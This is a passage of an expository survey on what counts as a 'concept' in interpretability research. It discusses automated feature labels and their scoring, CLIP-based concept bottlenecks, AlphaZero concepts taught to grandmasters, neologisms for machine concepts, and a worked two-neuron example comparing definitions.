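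A scorer may do well without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes feature labels. The activating passages nearly always had their strongest token marked and in the exact centre, while the other passages almost never had a mark there. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked scored 0.979, while the language models that read the labels scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct where the marks were, but the rule still scored 0.880 when the marks in the non-activating passages were placed at random.

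The language models may not have relied on the centre mark, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. The labels also carry some information. On ordinary text, where position didn't reveal the answer, one scorer's predictions for 49 features had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it used the right labels, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. But a high score means little without a comparison of this kind, and researchers still rely on such scores. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, cites its model's score of 0.866, against 0.605 for an ordinary model, as evidence that its neurons are easier to interpret.

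### Labels that describe the wrong end

A label based on the texts that activate a feature describes the feature's input, but many people who use labels want to know how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly for text about competition in business and finance. Strengthening it makes the model write about war. Both observations are needed to suggest what the feature does, which is to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

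In one test of labels, a feature was strengthened while the model wrote text, and a second model chose which of three sets of texts matched the label. For dictionary features in Gemma 2, the second model chose the right set about 49% of the time when labels were based on activating texts, compared with 33% by chance. Labels based on the words a feature promotes raised this to 55–57%, but they were worse at predicting what activates the feature. Labels that used both kinds of evidence did best on both tests.

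Some features are easy to describe only by their effect on the output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) mentions one that makes a model write words related to reputation but has no simple description of the inputs that activate it. A label that fits a feature's inputs well can also mislead someone who wants to steer a model. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features whose inputs match a concept are often poor at steering towards it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the general point that a feature more strongly associated with a behaviour does not necessarily have a larger effect on it.

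The effect can also change with the strength of the intervention. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" in a small Qwen model. The model included a disclaimer in 87.5% of its replies to questions about itself. Going by the label, strengthening the feature should have produced more disclaimers, but they eventually disappeared. At a medium strength the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those replies were fully coherent. They found a cleaner change of behaviour in Gemma 2, but none among the other top 50 Qwen features, where strong steering mostly ruined the text. So a label can fail to predict the effect of steering, but nobody knows how often this happens.

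### Phrases as concepts in image models

Researchers working with images often start from words. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, turns a picture into one vector and a text into another. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is high when the text suits the picture. A developer can therefore easily build a concept bottleneck model without human labels. The developer asks a language model for phrases that describe each class, such as "a grid pattern" for waffles. The similarity between a picture and a phrase is then treated as a measure of whether the picture shows what the phrase describes.

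A phrase can suit a picture without being true of it. "Wings" suits any photograph of a bird, even one where a branch hides the wings. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that CLIP's similarity scores don't reliably separate pictures that contain a concept from pictures that don't. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that CLIP's concept scores often disagreed with expert labels, even in models that classified the pictures accurately. CLIP also tends to treat a sentence as a bag of concepts. According to *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022), "A man is walking into the room" gets almost the same score as "A room is walking into the man".

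The best-known challenge to phrase lists came from Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*. Earlier work had improved CLIP's classifications by adding phrases from GPT-3 to the class name, as in "a waffle, which has a round shape", and averaging the similarities. Roth and colleagues replaced the phrases with random words and strings of characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m". These are the average accuracies over eight datasets:

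| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.34% |
| Descriptive phrases from GPT-3 | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| Random words and characters, plus a broad category such as "food" | 59.47% |

The likely reason is that averaging over many versions of a text gives a steadier estimate of the class name's meaning in CLIP. When Roth and colleagues used only the best-matching phrase for each class instead of averaging, accuracy fell, even though a phrase that described the picture should have helped most there. Meaning did help when it resolved an ambiguity. For example, "boxer" could be an athlete or a dog, and adding a broad category specifies which.

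Descriptions can still be useful. Saha, Van Horn and Maji (2024), in *Improved Zero-Shot Classification by Adapting VLMs with Text Descriptions*, also found that adding descriptions at test time didn't improve accuracy. But when they trained the model on descriptions as well, its accuracy on new kinds of birds and flowers rose by 4–5%. The descriptions evidently contained useful information that CLIP hadn't been using.

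Random concepts can also work in bottleneck models, for a different reason. Suppose a network's last layer has two neurons, a and b, and a developer replaces them with two randomly chosen mixtures that have impressive names:

"beak" = a + 2b

"feathers" = 3a − b

The final classifier can recover the original neurons, since a = ("beak" + 2 × "feathers") / 7 and b = (3 × "beak" − "feathers") / 7. It can therefore match the original network's accuracy, even though neither score is related to birds. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this and shows that models with real phrase lists do only slightly better than models with the same number of random concepts.

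Schmalwasser and colleagues then checked the concepts themselves on synthetic pictures of shapes, where the right answers are known. A bottleneck model that learned its concepts from CLIP's similarities got 56% of the concepts right but 99% of the classes. When they replaced its final classifier with one that applied the correct rule from concepts to classes, class accuracy fell to 54%. CLIP's mistakes were systematic, like those of someone who reports a boat whenever there is water. Random mistakes do less harm because they largely cancel out, and a model still got 98% of the concepts right after a random quarter of its training labels had been flipped. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary pictures, because plain shapes are unlike the photographs CLIP learned from.

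### Treating the label as a hypothesis

The best defence of words is that people have no better way to tell one another what part of a network does. A vector means nothing to a reader, and someone shown a set of photographs has to guess which shared property matters, as participants in the railway study did. A label also applies to cases nobody has looked at yet, so those cases can show that it is wrong. Even researchers who want to coin new words for what models represent still rely on language.

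This is a good defence if people treat the label as a hypothesis. Suppose a feature's label is "banks that lend money". If the label is right, the feature should be active for "lender" and "building society", and inactive for the bank of a river. A random sample of all the text that activates the feature, including text that activates it only weakly, should fit the label, and the label should predict activations much better than another feature's label would. Anyone who wants to steer with the feature would also have to strengthen it by several amounts and read what the model writes.

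When a label fails a test, researchers can revise it. *NeuronScope* automates this by having a language model propose a description, check how well the description predicts the neuron's activations, and revise it. About five rounds raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by 0.05–0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model and layer. More accurate labels may be longer and odder. "Days of the week except Thursday, and something about Philadelphia" would be more accurate for the neuron in GPT-2 XL than "days of the week", but few readers would think that the neuron stood for a concept.

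## Must a concept be one that people already have?

A label as odd as the one for the GPT-2 XL neuron may mean that the neuron doesn't stand for any concept, or that it stands for one that people don't have and so have no word for. The second explanation is possible only if concepts don't have to be human ones, and researchers disagree about that.

### What each definition is for

Many definitions of a concept require that people can understand it, for the same reason that the radiologist needed explanations in terms of bone spurs. A doctor who learns only that a network called a scan cancerous because unit 4,071 was active can't check the diagnosis. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes a similar point about compression. A good explanation describes many observations briefly, but brevity isn't enough, since zipping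 a document shortens it without making it easier to understand. The best explanation therefore depends partly on which concepts the reader already has.

Barez et al., in their survey of November 2026, define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across contexts. "A dog" and "words of praise" qualify, and so does a unit with no natural description in human terms. A concept therefore need not be interpretable to humans. This definition suits people who want to know what a model uses. Barez et al. point out that unknown failures are a core concern in AI safety, so methods that discover concepts may be more useful there than methods that need a list of concepts in advance.

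Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate concepts from explanations. The doctor's complaint shows that an explanation has to make sense to its reader. Unit 4,071 could still be a concept, just as "oxidation" is a concept even though a five-year-old wouldn't understand an explanation that used it.

Requiring concepts to be understandable would also rule out, by definition, what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts", which matter to a model's computation but which people couldn't understand even with help. We would then need another word to ask whether a model relies on such things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the conjecture that people can understand most or all of what matters "explanatory optimism". They offer no argument that it is true, but they think interpretability research depends on it.

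The broad definition may have the opposite problem of including too much. "Contains an even number of red pixels" is information that one can identify in many pictures, but few people would call it a concept. The requirement of human understanding gave researchers a way to exclude some of these cases, so anyone who drops it needs another test.

The set of human concepts also changes over time. Freiesleben points out that "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago. So there is a middle group of concepts that people don't have yet but could learn.

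### Kinds of ontology mismatch

An ontology mismatch occurs when a model divides up the world differently from the people explaining it. It can take several forms, shown here for an image classifier:

| Mismatch | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only people have the concept | "Borrowed", which a photograph of an umbrella doesn't show | A probe finds something that merely goes with it |
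| Only the model has the concept | A fine texture that predicts "sweater" | The explanation leaves it out or gives it a familiar name |
| The boundaries differ | A unit for stripes also responds to picket fences | The label is right for most images and wrong for the rest |
| The grain differs | Separate units respond to pinstripes and zebra stripes | A researcher finds one unit and thinks it covers all stripes |

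Words often don't match exactly between human languages either. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, mention the Dutch "gezelligheid", a sense of warmth and cosiness, sometimes with friendship, for which English has no single word. They draw human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles, but they expect that even the concepts in the overlap would differ on close inspection. If they are right, human and machine concepts normally have different boundaries, and the circles make the division between shared and unshared concepts look sharper than it is.

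### Is it still "striped"?

Suppose people apply "striped" to 40 of 100 images, and a unit in the network fires on 50. They agree on 35 striped images:

| | Unit fires | Unit doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say "striped" | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| People say "not striped" | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The usual scores are:

- Precision, the share of the unit's images that people call striped: 35/50 = 70%.
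- Recall, the share of striped images on which the unit fires: 35/40 = 87.5%.
- Overlap over union: 35/(35 + 5 + 15) = 64%.

A unit that fired on 50 random images would share about 20 with "striped", an intersection over union of 29%. The actual unit is clearly related to stripes. Whether it represents the same concept depends on what is in the 20 images where its firing doesn't match the label.

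If the 15 extra images show picket fences, radiators and ploughed fields, the unit probably detects parallel lines, which is a different concept, and "striped" is the wrong label even though it fits 70% of the time. But if all 20 disagreements are dark or blurred photographs, it seems fair to say that the unit detects stripes and sometimes makes mistakes.

The disagreements might also be borderline cases, such as tabby cats and wood grain, that people themselves disagree about. Suppose a second group of people applies "striped" to 44 images, 36 of which the first group also calls striped. The overlap divided by the union is 36/48 = 75%. We wouldn't normally say that the two groups have different concepts, so 75% is a fairer standard for the unit than 100%.

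The scores also depend on the collection. If someone adds 100 pictures of picket fences and the unit fires on all of them, precision drops to 35/150 = 23% even though the network hasn't changed. Anyone who compares concepts as sets, as Zhang and colleagues do, has the same difficulty, because they have to decide which images to include. It is more informative to choose new images that separate the candidates, such as a fence without stripes and a shirt with wavy stripes.

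### Patterns that people don't use

Adversarial examples gave early evidence that networks use patterns people don't. In one example, a researcher adds imperceptible noise to a photograph of a panda, and the network classifies it as a gibbon. As Freiesleben recounts, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that networks learn patterns that people don't use but that reliably predict the class in new natural images. They argued that many of the patterns behind adversarial errors are of this kind.

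Freiesleben's example is a texture typical of sweaters. It predicts sweaters well, but people probably ignore it because shape is an even better guide and easier to see from a distance. Freiesleben speculates that there are many more useful predictive concepts that people don't use than ones they do. People may still be able to understand a pattern they don't use. A knitted texture is easy to describe once somebody points it out, but we don't yet know whether people could ever understand the pattern that makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

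In 2022, Fahim Dalvi and colleagues looked for latent groupings in language models' activations without first fixing a list of concepts. Barez and colleagues cite this work to support the idea that a coherent, reusable unit may lack a natural description. A grouping alone is weak evidence for this, because someone still has to show that the model uses it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

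The best attempt to find a concept that only a model has, and to teach it to people, comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that it helps to solve a task, and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. They represent each concept as a vector in AlphaZero's activation space, and searched for new ones as follows:

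1. Choose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, prefer different moves. The difference probably reflects something that AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. For each position, take the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and some inferior lines that it considered. Find the sparsest non-zero vector v for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ is the activation in the preferred line and z⁻ the activation in an inferior one. (If the concept is something AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.)
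3. Test whether the concept is teachable. Take an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely finds the right move in positions that illustrate the concept, train it on some of these positions, and test it on others.
4. Test whether the concept is new, by trying to rebuild v from the main directions in human games and from those in AlphaZero's own games.

For step 2, suppose a layer has two neurons. The preferred line gives the activations (3, 1) and then (4, 2), while the inferior line gives (1, 1) and then (2, 2). The vector (1, 0) satisfies both inequalities using only the first neuron, so the method might return whatever that neuron measures as the concept.

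Step 4 uses a novelty score:

novelty = ‖v − best fit from k human directions‖² − ‖v − best fit from k AlphaZero directions‖²

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried. The teachability test had already removed 97.6% of the candidates, and this novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100.

"New" here means new relative to a sample of grandmaster games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. So an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play could count as new.

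Four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles, then studied three or four concepts each. They first solved four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without any label or description of the concept, and finally solved new puzzles. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
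| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

These results are encouraging, but the grandmasters may have learned something more general than the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed them to look for counterintuitive moves, although they think players this experienced are less susceptible. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions could have tested for this. The researchers made a similar comparison with their student networks, which learned a concept faster from its own examples than from random positions. But those examples also improved the networks' play in random positions, so some of what the networks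 learned was general.

It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it at once. The weakness later makes it worthwhile to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The individual ideas are familiar to chess players, but the way AlphaZero combines them seems new. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward.

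There is some evidence that people can learn to use a concept found inside a model before anyone can say what it is. By Freiesleben's standard, such a concept isn't quite a human concept yet, because nobody can communicate effectively about it.

### New words for what models know

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining words, or neologisms, for machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts that machines need to learn. A word is shorter than a description and combines with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat". Words that survive also tend to have a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to reuse, while "thing" conveys very little.

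A new word can also reduce confirmation bias. OpenAI found what it called a "sentiment neuron", a name that makes it easy to assume the neuron tracks what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call its concept sentiment_M (M for machine) as a reminder that it may differ from the human concept. In the example above, "striped_M" would make people less likely to forget the 15 extra images.

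Their method adds a word w to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, E_w:

minimise over E_w the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

Here x is a prompt containing the new word, y_c is an answer that shows the concept, y_r is one that doesn't, and L is a loss that falls as the model favours y_c more. The rest of the model is frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

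One new word made Gemma, a language model from Google, follow instructions about length much more often. Another made its answers more varied. Without it, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right one. The second word raised this chance considerably.

Both of those words teach the model a human concept, but a third was meant to teach people one of the model's concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word, good_M, on the best and worst. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers to requests for an "extremely good_M" response, and 3.2 to answers to requests for an "extremely not good_M" one. The second phrase could produce refusals, which Gemma often scored lowest, even though the training had never included "not". This shows that the word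 combines with others. But people learned from it that Gemma gives refusals low scores, which is easy to say in ordinary English.

### Do existing words suffice?

One objection to neologisms is that people can describe anything in the words they already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim agree that this may be possible, but think the descriptions could be too long to be practical. A later experiment gives some evidence on how much is lost by using only existing words.

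Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven concepts in a small Gemma model, such as flattery and short answers. They then asked the model what each word meant, had a stronger model summarise its replies, and put this English description into the prompt in place of the word. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples each one closed:

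| Concept | New word | English description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average the new words did better than the descriptions, but the difference comes from one concept, "frequent use of 'like'". Without it, the averages are 90% for the words and 92% for the descriptions. That concept also has a good description, "use the word 'like' a lot", which the procedure failed to find. Single synonyms did much worse, so existing words seem to suffice here if one can use enough of them.

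However, this was an easy test for existing words, because the researchers chose concepts that they could describe in English. A harder case was a new word for answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability. This concept also has a short English definition, but few people could recognise such answers even if they knew the definition. The new word produced these answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

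Another problem with existing words, seen in the same experiments, is that a model may not use them as people do. When the researchers asked for synonyms of the word they had trained for one-sentence answers, the list included "lack". They then added "Give me a lack answer" to questions for the original model, and the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini's median fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. An explanation that used "lack" in this sense would mislead readers, even though "lack" is an ordinary English word.

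Later work has mostly used neologisms to control models. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) trains new words that carry skills, so that a model can learn a skill without changes to its weights. The earlier method used the new word only in prompts, but *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also lets it appear in the text that a model learns to produce. In both cases, people choose what the word should mean. Far less work has gone into words for concepts that a model has and people don't, even though these words would test whether existing ones suffice.

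### Will models converge on human concepts?

Another objection is that the mismatch between models' concepts and people's will disappear without new words. The two overlap far more now than when models could barely write a paragraph, and larger models may eventually eliminate the difference. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that adversarial examples will probably persist, and that systems with superhuman abilities will contain knowledge that people lack.

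*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's representations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. This is better evidence for convergence than similar findings in language models, which could have picked up human concepts from human writing. But Schut and colleagues found their new concepts in the same system. The chess results therefore support convergence in the sense that models acquire the concepts people have, but not in the sense that they acquire no others.

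More recent evidence comes from a different chess model, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues trained probes on its layers to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre. The probes were up to 85% accurate in early layers but only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations.

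I don't think the probes show this. The early layers are close to the raw board, so a probe may itself compute whether a pawn controls the centre. The deeper layers have to produce a move, and they may drop information they no longer need. A fall in accuracy shows that a human concept has become harder to read, but it doesn't show that an alien one has replaced it. A single model also can't show whether better models are more or less like people.

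The researchers also tested the probes on Chess960, in which the pieces start in random places and memorised openings are useless. For example, their best method's accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. This suggests that what the probe found depends partly on familiar positions, so it doesn't cover exactly the same cases as the human concept.

Barez and colleagues list a related idea among the field's core hypotheses, that different networks converge on similar representations. Even if they do, those representations need not match human concepts. Two classifiers could both rely on the same sweater texture, which would be evidence for a shared concept that people don't use.

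### Telling an unnamed concept from noise

If concepts don't need human names, researchers need some other way to rule out noise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether an activation represents a property Z. The first two, information (a probe can read Z from the activation) and use (the model needs that information for its task), are close to Freiesleben's two conditions. The third is misrepresentation, which means that copying the activation from an input that has Z into a run on an input that lacks it should make the model more likely to treat the second input as having Z.

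The information test is hard to apply to an unnamed unit because nobody has labels for Z. Defining Z as "whatever the unit fires on" doesn't help, since any unit, even a random one, would then pass perfectly. Looking for a theme in the examples the unit fires on isn't reliable either, especially if neurons have the odd offshoots that Cammarata describes.

Teaching offers a way around this. Researchers could show a learner some inputs on which the unit fires and some on which it doesn't, then ask the learner to predict its response to new inputs from a different source. They should use both people and a student network as learners, and repeat the test with random groups of inputs as a control. The results would mean different things:

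| Student network predicts the unit | People predict the unit | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A regularity that people can learn and could name |
| Yes | No | A regularity that people lack, or that needs better teaching |
| No | Yes | A regularity that people recognise but the student is too weak to learn |
| No | No | No evidence of a concept |

The GPT-2 XL neuron would probably do badly, because its other examples give no hint that "Thursday" is an exception.

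A unit can be predictable without being a concept, as the features from the copy of GPT-2 with random weights showed, so it must also pass the tests of use and misrepresentation. For the sweater texture, removing the unit should make the network worse at recognising sweaters, and copying its activation into a run on a picture of a shoe should make "sweater" a more likely answer. If these results hold for photographs from many sources, the texture is a good candidate for a concept even if nobody has a word for it. If they hold only for pictures from one shop's catalogue, the unit may be responding to how that shop lights its sweaters.

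## One network explained under each definition

The definition of a concept determines what evidence a researcher needs to show that a network has the concept of a sweater texture, and what evidence would count against that claim.

| A concept is | The user supplies | Methods that apply | The explanation asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A set of examples | Positive and contrast examples | TCAV, matching units to the set | The network treats these examples differently from those | New examples of the same kind that it doesn't treat differently |
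| A named attribute | A vocabulary and labelled training data | Concept bottleneck models | The output depends on these attributes | Scores that carry other information, or that ignore the attribute |
| A direction | Labelled examples or counterfactual pairs | Linear probes, steering vectors | Moving along one vector strengthens the concept | Pairs whose differences point in different directions |
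| A subspace or region | Labelled examples, or a number of dimensions | Concept activation regions, multi-dimensional concept discovery | Instances occupy this part of the activation space | Instances outside it or other inputs inside it |
| A causal variable | Inputs that differ only in the concept | Rewritten inputs, interchange interventions | Changing the concept changes the output | An output that stays the same when the concept changes |
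| A model-native unit | Unlabelled inputs | Sparse autoencoders, followed by interventions | The network itself reuses this unit | A unit that has no effect, or that disappears with another seed |

Some methods, such as TCAV, belong in more than one row.

### Five images and two neurons

An invented network shows how much explanations can differ between definitions. One layer has two neurons, z₁, which responds to vertical edges, and z₂, which responds to horizontal edges. The rest of the network computes the score for the class "bar code" as z₁ − z₂.

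| Image | Activation | Striped? | z₁ + z₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright stripes | (2, 0) | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Level stripes | (0, 2) | Yes | 2 | −2 |
| Diagonal stripes | (2, 2) | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Blank wall | (0, 0) | No | 0 | 0 |
| Chequerboard | (4, 4) | No | 8 | 0 |

Suppose someone asks whether the bar-code score depends on stripes.

If concepts are directions, this layer doesn't have the concept "striped". No straight line separates the striped images from the rest, because the midpoint of the upright and level stripes, (1, 1), lies between the wall and the chequerboard. The best line classifies four of the five images correctly. The points are symmetric between the neurons, so a fitted probe gives both neurons the same weight, and moving along its vector leaves the score unchanged. TCAV would be erratic here because the gradient is the same for every image, so a slight tilt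 in the vector between runs would switch the TCAV score between 0 and 1.

A researcher who starts from examples could easily miss this. The wall and the chequerboard have an average activation of (2, 2). If all the positive examples have upright stripes, the vector from that average to the positive examples is (0, −2). Moving along this vector raises the bar-code score, so the TCAV score is 1. If they all have level stripes, the vector is (−2, 0) and the TCAV score is 0. Two researchers who chose these different sets of examples would probably both call their vector "striped", but they would report opposite results about the same network.

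Someone looking for a stripe neuron might choose z₁ with a threshold of 1. It is active for two of the three striped images and for the chequerboard, so its overlap with "striped" is two images out of a union of four, or 0.5. That is far above the 0.04 that Network Dissection requires, although the neuron is never active for horizontal stripes.

The region where z₁ + z₂ is between 1 and 6 captures the concept exactly, since it contains all three striped images and neither of the other two. Two dictionary features could mark out this region together, as the separation theorems allow, if one is active when the sum is above 1 and the other when it is below 6. But moving the wall from (0, 0) to (1, 1) takes it into the region and leaves its score at 0, so the network doesn't use the concept along that axis, even though the concept can be read from the layer.

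Under the causal definition, the effect of "striped" depends on which stripes are painted on the wall. Vertical stripes raise the score by 2, horizontal stripes lower it by 2, and diagonal stripes don't change it. If all three are equally common, the average causal effect is zero, even though two of the three affect the score. If 90% of the stripes are vertical and 10% are horizontal, the average effect is 1.6. Neither average shows that "striped" is too coarse a variable for this network.

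A concept bottleneck model with "striped" as its only attribute couldn't reproduce the score either, since it would pass on the same value for upright and level stripes. Its developer would have to add attributes for orientation. Someone who starts from the network instead would find z₁ − z₂, which measures how much more upright than level a pattern is. This quantity completely determines the output, but it has the same value for diagonal stripes, a blank wall and a chequerboard, so the label "striped" would be misleading. Because the network has only one output, we also can't tell whether it reuses this quantity, as a model-native concept requires.

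Testing one concept at a time can mislead as well. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, point out that a sensitivity score doesn't show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for an output. They therefore erase some concepts and keep others to find minimal sets that preserve or change the output. In some pictures of ships, keeping "harbour" was enough to preserve the classifier's answer, but changing the answer required erasing "bay" and "countryside" together.

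The faster algorithms of Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original one. This assumption is false for the bar-code network. Erasing both kinds of edge from the chequerboard leaves the score at 0, but restoring only the upright edges raises it to 4. Canizales and colleagues give evidence that the assumption holds for their classifiers, but anyone using the method on another network would have to check it.

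### A common notation for the methods

Kůr and colleagues put most of these methods into one mathematical framework. A concept is a function c from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1. To find it in a network, a researcher needs a probe π, which extracts a representation from the activation, and a function σ, which turns that representation into a degree of presence:

c(x) = σ(π(h(x)))

For the stripe region, π adds the two neurons' activations, and σ gives 1 if the sum is between 1 and 6, and 0 otherwise. TCAV's π is a weighted sum plus a constant, and its σ checks whether the result is positive. The representation can also be a whole vector, as in a concept embedding model.

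Keeping the three apart prevents some confusion. The concept is fully present in both upright and diagonal stripes, but their representations differ (2 and 4), so two researchers can agree on the concept and disagree about its representation.

Methods that discover concepts usually also have a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the representations. Kůr and colleagues use it to prove a bound on how much of the network's behaviour the concepts can miss:

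MCE ≤ FE ≤ L · RE

All the errors are root mean squares over a set of inputs:

- RE, the reconstruction error, is the distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one.
- FE, the fidelity error, is the difference between the network's output and its output from the rebuilt activation.
- MCE, the model completeness error, is the smallest error that any function of the concept representations could achieve in predicting the network's output.
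- L is the most that the output can change when the activation moves by a distance of 1.

The first inequality holds because the decoder followed by the rest of the network is one such function, so the best function can't do worse. The second holds because the rest of the network can magnify a reconstruction error by a factor of at most L.

In the bar-code network, L is √2, or about 1.41. Suppose a method may keep only one number per image and rebuilds the activation from it:

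| Number kept | RE | L · RE | FE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₂ | 0.89 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| z₁ − z₂ | 2.97 | 4.20 | 0 | 0 |

A method that minimises reconstruction error would keep the sum, which accounts for 82% of the variance in the activations. But the sum is useless for predicting the score, since its error of 1.26 is the same as that from guessing 0 for every image. The difference reconstructs the activations much less accurately but predicts the score perfectly. A small reconstruction error guarantees that the concepts are nearly complete if L is moderate, but a large one doesn't show that they are incomplete.

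Kůr and colleagues also measured how loose the bound is for ResNet-50, an image classifier, using five discovery methods. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth at an earlier cut. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that had little effect on the rest of the network, so it seems unwise to choose between discovery methods by reconstruction error alone.

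The guarantee doesn't cover TCAV or concept activation regions, because they have no decoder. It also doesn't establish whether the concepts mean anything to people, which Kůr and colleagues say requires separate evaluation. The framework lets researchers state different definitions in the same terms, but even "contains an even number of red pixels" counts as a concept under it.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* instead defines a concept as a set of sentences T paired with a set of objects M, where M contains exactly the objects that satisfy every sentence in T, and T contains exactly the sentences that are true of every object in M. Suppose the only available sentences are "it is striped" and "it has edges". The three striped images form a concept with both sentences. The three images that activate neuron 1 don't form one, because the only sentence true of all of them is "it has edges",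 which is also true of level stripes. Adding the sentence "it has upright edges" would make them a concept without any change to the network. Under Kůr and colleagues' definition, the neuron with its threshold defines a concept with or without that sentence.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Toy networks can exaggerate, so it is worth asking how often real methods disagree. The largest comparison is by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They took 500 descriptions of dictionary features in two Gemma 2 models and had a language model write texts that did or didn't express each description. Some of the negative texts used a related word in a different sense. Each method then had two jobs:

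- For detection, it had to tell the two groups of texts apart. The score is the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.
- For steering, it had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low.

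These are averages over four layers, two in each model:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One vector trained for both jobs (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Dictionary feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without looking inside the model | 0.914 | – |
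| Dictionary feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear probe and the difference between averages detect concepts equally well, but the difference between averages steers more than twice as well. Choosing the dictionary feature by its detection score raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 and made steering slightly worse.

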